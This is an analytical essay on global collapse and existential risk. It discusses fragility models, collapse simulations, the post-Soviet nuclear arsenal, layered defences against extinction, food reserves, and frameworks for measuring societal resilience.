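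Sienicki and Sienicki count a civilisation as recovered if it has regained the capacity for a viable future, whatever its institutions and technology. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), gives his main conclusion in a comment on A Happier World's script. He thinks extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

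### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilisation that invents it, unless the civilisation has first changed how it governs itself. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that civilisation could be in danger even without black balls, because technologies that may each be useful and fairly safe can together make society so fragile that a complete collapse eventually becomes almost certain.

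His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing. But if each part has an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. The danger therefore comes more from efficiency without spare capacity than from complexity itself.

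Farming shows how dependence can grow. A family farm once needed the family, some draught animals and a blacksmith, and could borrow from its neighbours if something broke. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and its neighbours may be unable to help if these fail because they rely on the same ones. Companies often do not know what they depend on. After the tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory in Japan.

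Manheim thinks markets will not correct this. A company can lose no more than it owns, even if its failure would cost others far more, so it spends too little on preventing failure. Moderate spending on safety could even make the eventual collapse worse, because if failures are rare but still possible, engineers have longer to build new systems on top of a hidden weakness.

He recognises that fragility would lead to collapse only under certain conditions:

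- People cannot return to simpler technology, because the old equipment and skills have gone.
- Failures are rare enough for systems to become too complex to maintain or replace in time.
- One failure causes others, or many systems depend on the same part.

These conditions are plausible for some industries, but it is much harder to show that they hold for the whole world at once. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, since engineers designed them to survive the loss of individual machines. The hypothesis also gives no date. Under it, collapse becomes almost certain if technology keeps developing indefinitely, which could mean in fifty years or five thousand, so we cannot use it to predict whether a breakdown would come before an existential catastrophe.

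Manheim also does more to explain why systems would fail than why nobody could recover. A farmer who loses satellite navigation, for example, can still plant potatoes. But his argument weakens Rodriguez's for later collapses, because her estimate relies on a billion or more subsistence farmers and economic development is reducing their number. If nearly everyone depended on automated farms by 2100, a collapse then could be harder to survive than one today.

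### A model of collapse and recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years. They wanted to know how long a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect, but the model also shows how collapse and recovery might alternate.

Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock reaches zero, or earlier if a random hazard strikes. It then stays inactive for a set number of years, gets back a fixed fraction of its original stock, and starts again.

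In the scenario called Ouroboros, the civilisation starts with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after 615 years. After 70 inactive years it gets back 35 per cent of the original stock, or 280 units, which lasts another 215 years. It then collapses again, is inactive for another 70 years and is active for the last 30. In total it is active for 860 of the 1,000 years, or 86 per cent. The published average, which allows for some random variation in the inputs, is about 87 per cent. If the civilisation got back 60 per cent of its stock instead of 35, it would collapse only once in the 1,000 years.

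Seven of the ten civilisations collapsed in all 200 of their simulated runs. Blanco and colleagues then varied four inputs, one at a time, for these seven.

| Input | Range tested | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources regained after a collapse | 10–80% | One of the two largest in most scenarios |
| Resources used each year | 0.1–2.5 units | One of the two largest in most scenarios |
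| Length of the inactive period | 5–100 years | Usually more gradual |
| Chance of a hazard each year | 0–0.5% | Usually more gradual, but the largest in one scenario |

The exception is a high-technology civilisation called Sword of Damocles. Its resources would last 1,600 years, but a hazard strikes about once every 200 years, so reducing the hazard helps most. Blanco and colleagues conclude that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing existential hazards.

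The model gives this conclusion little support. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose its inputs to fit stories about the future, rather than measuring them. Two civilisations never collapse, because the researchers set both their resource use and their hazards to zero. A supposedly low-impact society, Living with the Land, is active only 38 per cent of the time, mainly because they gave it the highest resource use. The ranking also depends on the range tested for each input. Resource use varies 25-fold, and a narrower range would have made it look less important.

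They also found that the share of technology surviving a collapse made almost no difference. This follows from their equations, in which technology affects neither resource use nor hazards. In the model, a society that kept its engineers and libraries would recover no faster unless the researchers also changed the other inputs, as they suggest doing to represent stores of knowledge and seeds.

The model's main limitation is that it cannot be used to judge whether a collapse would be permanent. In it, a hazard always causes a collapse and never extinction, and every collapse ends on schedule. Each recovery also restores the same amount of resources, so a tenth collapse is no harder to recover from than the first. Blanco and colleagues show how recovery and resource use could matter, but the case for permanent collapse rests on the possibility that recovery fails or gets harder each time, which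 their model excludes.

### Whether breakdown or existential catastrophe would come first

Suppose the chance of a worldwide breakdown is s each year, the chance of an existential catastrophe is x, and neither changes. If one of them happens, the chance that it is the breakdown is

s / (s + x)

If the yearly chance is 0.5 per cent for breakdown and 0.1 per cent for existential catastrophe, the chance that breakdown comes first, with no time limit, is 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. Over a century, there is about a 38 per cent chance that breakdown comes first, an 8 per cent chance that existential catastrophe does, and a 55 per cent chance that neither happens. Doubling both yearly rates would make the first event likely to happen sooner but would not change which is more likely to come first.

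Published guesses also suggest that collapse is more likely to come before an existential catastrophe than after one. Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20 to 50 per cent, or about 0.3 to 0.9 per cent a year. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, or 0.18 per cent a year. Together these imply a 62 to 84 per cent chance that collapse comes first. But both estimates are personal judgements, and Kemp does not define collapse by basic needs.

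The assumption of constant rates matters even more. Suppose all the existential risk comes from one technology that will arrive in exactly twenty years. If the chance of a breakdown is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one before the technology arrives is only 9.5 per cent, however dangerous the technology is. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade or two should therefore think a breakdown is fairly unlikely to come first, unless AI itself makes one much more likely in the meantime.

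### Whether a breakdown adds to the total risk

The order of events would matter less if a breakdown left later existential risk unchanged. The following comparison uses invented numbers to show how a breakdown could change the total risk.

Suppose an intact world faces a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year for a century and is safe after that. Its total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent.

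Now suppose a breakdown comes first, with a 5 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers. If it does recover, rebuilding takes a century, with a risk of 0.05 per cent a year. The rebuilt world then faces the same dangerous century as before. The chance of surviving all three stages is 0.95 × 0.951 × 0.905, or about 82 per cent, so the total risk is about 18 per cent, nearly double what it would be without the breakdown.

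The next table changes some of the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Risk without a breakdown | Risk after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Recovery is certain | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| The dangerous century carries no risk after a breakdown | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Recovery is certain, and a breakdown cuts the yearly risk of the dangerous century to a quarter | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| The dangerous century carries 1% a year, or 0.5% after a breakdown | 63.4% | 45.3% |
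| Rebuilding takes 1,000 years | 9.5% | 47.9% |
| The danger never ends, and both worlds face 200 years | 18.1% | 18.2% |

With the original numbers, wiser survivors could not make up for the breakdown even if they removed all the later danger, because the risk of not recovering and the risk during rebuilding already add up to 9.6 per cent. A breakdown reduces the total risk only if recovery is very likely and the survivors also handle the dangerous century much better, or if the intact world was in far greater danger to begin with. At 1 per cent a year, the later risk is so large that halving it outweighs the dangers of breakdown and rebuilding.

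The result also depends on whether the danger ends. The original comparison assumes that a world that survives its dangerous century is safe for good, so a breakdown only delays that century and adds new risks before it. If the danger continues indefinitely, a breakdown replaces a dangerous century with a less dangerous one of rebuilding, and the worlds with and without a breakdown face almost the same risk over 200 years. The world with the breakdown would then face slightly less risk if its chance of not recovering were below 4.9 per cent.

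The estimate for the long rebuilding period probably exaggerates the risk, because a rate of 0.05 per cent a year is unlikely to last a thousand years. Old weapons would decay, and a farming society could not easily replace them. All these figures leave out deaths in the collapse itself, perhaps billions, which would be reason enough to prevent it even if a collapse slightly reduced existential risk.

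### Why a breakdown might make later risk smaller or larger

The best argument that a breakdown would reduce risk is that dangerous technology needs a working industrial world. Advanced AI depends on chips that very few factories can make, using machines from a single Dutch company. If that supply chain failed, research on the largest models would stop and the existing chips would wear out, which could delay advanced AI by centuries.

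A delay helps only if people use it to become safer. Survivors would also lose the laboratories that develop vaccines, the telescopes used to find asteroids, and most research on making AI safe. If these defences took as long to rebuild as the dangerous technologies, the rebuilt world would be no better prepared than ours.

Survivors might be wiser, since they would know that a civilisation like ours can fail. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and were fighting a larger war within twenty years. After the Second World War they founded the United Nations, and the great powers have not fought another war on that scale, but they also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The memory might also fade if rebuilding took 200 years, because the people who next faced dangerous technology would know of the breakdown only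 from history books.

However, weapons can outlast the governments that control them. Many nuclear warheads would become less reliable without maintenance because they need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years. But highly enriched uranium stays usable for far longer than any state has lasted, and a group that had some could make a crude bomb. Libraries that helped people rebuild could also preserve knowledge of how to make dangerous pathogens.

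Cooperation would also be harder. Countries today can negotiate because their governments can keep promises on their people's behalf. After a breakdown, hundreds of small powers might hold territory, some with old weapons, and none could be sure how many the others had. They would also have strong reasons to rebuild quickly, since the first to regain industry could dominate the rest. That would repeat the race between states that makes some technologies dangerous now.

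Belfield's question about values may matter most in the long run. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize the remaining food, so the first leaders after the collapse might be people who were good at taking things by force. Their rule need not last, and the descendants of violent conquerors have often built tolerant societies. But if a harsh regime were the first to reindustrialise, it might have no rival strong enough to oppose it, and could then use advanced technology to stay in power permanently.

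These arguments are hard to weigh because nobody has observed a worldwide breakdown. The most certain effect is a delay to dangerous technology, but the value of that delay depends on the other effects. The argument that a breakdown would make people wiser is weaker than the argument that it would make them cooperate less, because food and trust would be short immediately, whereas better institutions would have to last until dangerous technology returned. On present evidence, a breakdown looks more likely to raise existential risk than to lower it, unless the risk to an intact world is already very high.

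### The Soviet nuclear arsenal after 1991

The Soviet Union is the only state with a large nuclear arsenal to have broken up. When it dissolved in December 1991, it had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also had long-range missiles or bombers, and Ukraine's arsenal became the third-largest in the world.

The breakup of the Soviet Union caused great hardship. Russia's economic output fell by about 40 per cent during the 1990s, and Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. But it was not a complete collapse in the basic-needs sense, because most people still had food, heat and some kind of government.

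Control of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and material weakened as the country collapsed. During the failed coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off President Gorbachev's communications for three days, including his link to the system for authorising a nuclear launch. Later, guards and scientists at nuclear sites went months without pay. In 1993 a naval officer broke into a poorly guarded store near Murmansk and took more than four kilograms of enriched uranium, which the authorities recovered the following year. Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a metal plant, enough for about twenty bombs.

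Governments nevertheless secured most of the arsenal. Soviet and then Russian forces moved the shorter-range weapons to Russia by mid-1992, and by the end of 1996 the other three states had given up all their warheads. In late 1991 the US Congress had agreed to spend up to $400 million of the defence budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States flew the uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994. Over twenty years it also bought 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, diluted for use in power stations, and it joined other countries in paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

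The breakup therefore reduced one existential risk while creating others. It ended the confrontation most likely to cause a worldwide nuclear war, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. A nuclear state broke up without a nuclear disaster, and no known terrorist group obtained a working bomb.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations, the debts and the chain of command, so most of the weapons always had an owner. The other three states wanted recognition, money and security, and the United States could offer these because its economy and government were intact. After a worldwide breakdown, nobody would have the money and aircraft to collect another country's uranium. The Soviet case is good evidence that other countries can contain the danger when one nuclear state breaks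 up, but weak evidence that they could do so if several broke up together.

The Soviet collapse also shows how long political effects can take to appear. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion while warning other countries about its nuclear forces. Ukraine had never had full control of the missiles, so keeping them might not have protected it. But governments deciding whether to build or give up nuclear weapons now know that the promise failed to stop Russia.

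## What resilience to existential risk can mean

Past populations may have coped better with setbacks when they experienced them more often, but people could not recover from extinction and try again. However, extinction would have to happen in steps, and people have practice at stopping some of those steps.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a danger must get through to kill everyone. Suppose terrorists want to release an engineered virus. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, for example if companies that sell synthetic DNA refuse the terrorists' order. If the virus gets out, response keeps it from becoming a global catastrophe, through early detection and quarantine. If that fails, resilience keeps the global catastrophe from ending humanity, perhaps because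 the virus never reaches some isolated communities. This is a narrow use of "resilience", since the term usually also covers responding well.

Let c be the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e the chance that resilience fails once both have. The chance of extinction is then

p = c × g × e

If these chances are 10, 20 and 10 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction to 0.1 per cent.

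Relative improvements therefore matter more than absolute ones. Cutting the chance of failure by five percentage points halves it for prevention, from 10 to 5 per cent, but lowers it by only a quarter for response, from 20 to 15. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three chances of failure a given sum could halve the most times. The cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three. They make an exception for large asteroids. The damage from an impact would be global almost at once, leaving little for response to do, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

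Prevention has a further advantage, because halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that stop short of extinction, while halving e does nothing for their victims. If the two cost the same, anyone who also cares about these lesser catastrophes should prefer prevention.

The model partly makes up for missing experience, because people have often practised the first two layers. Health officials have contained many outbreaks, including SARS in 2003, and can study why they succeeded. The last layer has no such record, because no modern catastrophe has come close to killing everyone. Any figure for e is therefore largely a guess, and the total is no more reliable than e.

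### What a breakdown does to all three layers

A breakdown could weaken every layer at once. Unpaid guards might lose track of dangerous pathogens, closed laboratories could not detect an outbreak, and communities that had already eaten their food reserves could not wait for it to pass. The table compares a breakdown that doubles all three chances of failure with one that makes catastrophes rarer but weakens the other two layers.

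| State of society | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| After a breakdown that doubles every chance of failure | 20% | 40% | 20% | 1.6% |
| After a breakdown that makes catastrophes rarer | 2.5% | 40% | 20% | 0.2% |

In the second row the risk is eight times as high (2 × 2 × 2), although each layer is only twice as weak. The third row might describe a danger that needs advanced technology, which survivors could not build. Even then, the breakdown would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe to a quarter to offset the damage to the other layers.

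These numbers also show that treating the layers as independent can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a breakdown of the kind in the second row comes first. The overall risk of extinction is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.55 per cent. Averaging each layer separately gives failure rates of 12.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent, which multiply to only 0.39 per cent. This is too low because a society whose prevention has just failed is more likely than average to have broken down already, so its other defences are probably weak too. The formula gives the right answer only if g and e reflect this dependence.

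Nearly three-quarters of the extinction risk in this example (0.4 of the 0.55 per cent) comes from the one case in four in which civilisation breaks down. Preventing breakdowns can therefore reduce extinction risk even if no breakdown could kill everyone by itself.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their advice on spending but give a real example of one disaster disabling the precautions against another. In 1977 a terrorist attack closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and air traffic controllers sent its flights to a smaller airport on Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the usual route to the runway, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway, where two collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Layers can also weaken without any disaster, for instance if countries become so specialised that none can manage alone.

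### Reserves, backups, spare capacity and trust

General resilience comes from things that help in many kinds of emergency, such as stored food, backup systems, spare hospital beds and trust between people. People can build it without knowing which emergency is coming.

*No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 review of research on seven kinds of global catastrophe, from nuclear war to solar storms and pandemics, found no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia did best overall, but even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation. The features that helped most often were isolation, growing one's own food, good government and decentralised systems, but according to the review these often conflict. For example, an island can keep a virus out by closing its ports, but may then run short of imported fuel.

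Food reserves are the easiest of these to assess. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the world's stocks would last about six months. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) estimates that the United States could live on its stocks for 21 to 22 months if it lost all its crops in September, just before the main harvest, and for almost 70 months if it lost them in December. To make the stocks last that long, Americans would have to ration food, waste much less of it, and stop using crops for animal feed and fuel.

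A larger reserve would be expensive but affordable. One person needs about 220 kilograms of grain to get 2,100 kilocalories a day for a year. At $250 a tonne, that grain would cost $55, or about $440 billion for eight billion people, excluding storage. The reserve would take more than half of a year's world cereal harvest, so governments would have to buy the grain slowly to avoid causing hunger.

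Trade is a backup only for local failures. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues modelled a severe loss of sunlight. In their model, many countries lost 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports. Countries could reduce their losses by changing what they grow and whom they buy from. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) criticises models that assume countries would not make these changes, but it also warns that one country's changes can harm others.

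COVID-19 provided some evidence about spare capacity and trust. Germany had about four times as many intensive-care beds per person as Italy, and took in Italian and French patients in the spring of 2020. Its first wave was also milder, so the beds explain only part of its lower death toll. A 2022 comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another more. This is a correlation, and trusting countries differ from others in many ways. Governments would also find it harder to build trust than to stockpile wheat, because nobody knows what it would cost to increase trust.

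### Defences against named threats

A society can also prepare for one particular danger. This usually gives more protection for the money if that danger comes, but little if a different one does.

Resilient foods, such as seaweed and gas-fed bacteria, are the most developed example of resilience to the loss of harvests. García Martínez and colleagues say such a food must feed a large share of the world's people, stay in production when other resources are scarce, and become available before stored food runs out.

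Richards tested the idea with an extreme case, in which every crop in the United States dies overnight and Americans cannot fish or trade. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the country's electricity supply. Growing edible bacteria on natural gas, which companies already do to make animal feed, looks much more practical. Feeding everyone this way would take about 16 per cent of the country's gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and $530 billion of new factories, or 1.9 per cent of a year's economic output. The bacteria do not provide a complete diet, so people would also need other foods or supplements. Some farming could continue in a nuclear or volcanic winter, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that a mixture of resilient foods could then provide an adequate diet.

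Preparing would cost far less than building the plants. Rivers and colleagues assume $30 million to $300 million of technical work and planning worldwide in their most hopeful scenario. But all this evidence comes from calculations and models. García Martínez and colleagues leave trials of rapid deployment to future work, so nobody yet knows whether a country could build enough plants before its food ran out. Richards sees little room for error if the crops failed in September. A government could learn a lot by building one plant at emergency speed.

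The new foods also depend on general resilience. In the model by Rivers and colleagues, Nigeria runs short of food within six months, so without trade most of the new foods arrive too late to prevent starvation. Gas-fed bacteria would be useless after a cyberattack or solar storm that shut down industry worldwide. Farmers could still grow food, but without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machines, yields of the main crops would fall by 35 to 48 per cent. Stored grain would help in both disasters until it ran out.

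Refuges are places where some people could survive a disaster that killed everyone else. There is good evidence that isolation can keep out a disease. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died in the influenza pandemic. In nearby Western Samoa, where officials let an infected ship land its passengers, about a fifth of the people died.

Specially built refuges might not add as much. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground shelters that are always occupied. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, replies that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide most of the benefit. A new refuge would prevent extinction only in a disaster that killed all of these people but spared those inside. It might survive a pandemic that reached every island, but not a hostile agent looking for survivors.

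A settlement on another planet could survive some disasters that reached the whole Earth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that supporters of such a settlement must show a benefit against specific threats, after counting its full cost and comparing it with alternatives on Earth. Even if harvests were failing, Earth would have air pressure, gravity and accessible water. A settlement that relied on regular supplies from Earth could also fail if a war destroyed the launch sites.

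Pandemic defences have the best record, because COVID-19 tested vaccines, quarantine and disease surveillance on a large scale. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparing for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 comes once in 59 years. If each one caused the same economic loss, the preparations would pay for themselves by preventing about 13 per cent of it. This is a strong case for the spending, but it doesn't show that the same defences would stop a pathogen designed to evade them.

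### Attempts to measure resilience

Governments would find it easier to choose among these measures if they could tell how resilient they already were. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess this for dangers from advanced AI. They look at three qualities of a country:

- Vulnerability covers the conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
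- Coping capacity covers what helps right after a shock, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and cybersecurity staff. (One possible stand-in for the number of such staff is the number of people who use GitHub, a website for sharing computer code.)
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more specialists or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

They chose possible indicators of resilience to two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and tested them on Australia. They found some weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But they did not give Australia a score, partly because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. They also left out loss of control over AI, the danger closest to an existential risk, because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess how well a country could deal with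 it.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. It uses 16 indicators, such as how much freedom the agents have, whether someone can stop them quickly, and whether the company reports incidents. The researchers tried it on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Microsoft disclosed most about safety measures that also helped to sell its products, such as security tools, and less about emergency shutdowns or compensating people its agents harmed. The results show what Microsoft discloses, not what it does. Simons and colleagues did not turn them into a score either.

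Neither version has yet produced scores that anyone could compare with outcomes. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that score well on the indicators have fewer or less serious incidents, but leave this to future research.

An older index shows why such tests are necessary. For biological threats to Australia, Gandhi and colleagues drew on the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their preparedness for epidemics. In 2019 it ranked the United States first, but the country went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. A comparison of 177 countries found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. A later study used excess deaths, which include deaths missing from official figures, and adjusted for the age of each population. It found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. Researchers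 can disagree about whether the index predicted outcomes even after a pandemic that killed millions, so an index for a danger that has never occurred can at best list things that ought to help.

Even accurate indicators would be hard to combine. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of failing at each of the three layers, and another has chances of 5, 5 and 50 per cent. Both average 20 per cent, but the first country's chance of failing at all three is 0.8 per cent and the second's is 0.125 per cent.

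### Objections to resilience as a goal

Some threats might leave no survivors to adapt or recover. David Scott Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks AI could surpass human intelligence within about five years and may be more likely than not to cause human extinction. He writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

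The layered model supports part of this. If nobody could survive a hostile superintelligence, e for that danger is 100 per cent, and food stores or shelters would not lower it. Money to reduce that risk should then go to prevention and perhaps response. But preparations for other dangers would be wasted only if extinction were certain, and Krueger says it is not. If there is even a 40 per cent chance that humanity avoids extinction, people will still need protection from pandemics and famine.

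General resilience can also help prevent existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate when it faces an extinction-level threat. A ban on powerful AI, for example, would need governments that could inspect data centres, trace chips and keep their promises to one another for decades. Countries in famine or civil war would struggle to do this. The argument fails if the danger arrives before stronger institutions can make a difference, so people who expect superintelligence within five years have good reason to prioritise a ban.

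Safer societies may also take more risks. Suppose new food reserves halve the chance that resilience fails, from 10 to 5 per cent, but leaders feel so reassured that they take risks which double the chance of a catastrophe, from 10 to 20 per cent. The risk of extinction is still 0.2 per cent, but a catastrophe is twice as likely. Gandhi and colleagues come close to encouraging this when they suggest that an AI system that can carry out some cyberattacks might be a lower priority in a country with good cyber defences. Criminals in that country could still use the system against a country with weaker defences.

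Evidence from road safety suggests that protection doesn't always make people more reckless. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had saved no lives overall because drivers responded by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied American seat-belt laws and found that belts did save lives, with no clear sign of more reckless driving. This may not hold for leaders with private bunkers, who may expect a war to harm other people, whereas reckless drivers risk their own lives. The best safeguard against such risk-taking is to keep the limits on dangerous activities the same however well prepared a society becomes. It also helps to choose protections that cover everyone, such as food reserves, over ones that cover only decision-makers.

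Simons and colleagues consider a related complaint, that talk of resilience lets companies create dangers and leaves everyone else to adjust. They respond by proposing to measure what companies contribute to resilience. This answer is partly convincing, because their trial found that Microsoft, in its guidance, passes much of the responsibility for safe use to its customers. The same complaint could apply to Bernardi and colleagues' framework for adapting to AI if governments used it in place of controls on developers.

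Finally, resilience might preserve a bad order. A dictatorship with full granaries, loyal troops and backup communications could survive shocks that would otherwise bring it down. Gandhi and colleagues recognise a tension between coping, which tends to keep a system as it is, and transformation, which may require replacing it.

The usual reply is that a society should protect its essential functions rather than the people in power, as Meiji Japan did. *No Place to Hide?* also lists democracy and low inequality among the features that help countries through catastrophes, which suggests that good government and resilience often go together.

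This reply works better as a definition than as a guarantee, because a ruler who controls the only food reserve can use it to reward supporters and starve opponents. Anyone who designs a reserve therefore has to decide who will control it as well as how much grain to store. Many local stores would be harder for one ruler to seize than a single national one, and a single fire or flood could not destroy them all. But they would cost more to run, and some local officials would steal from them.
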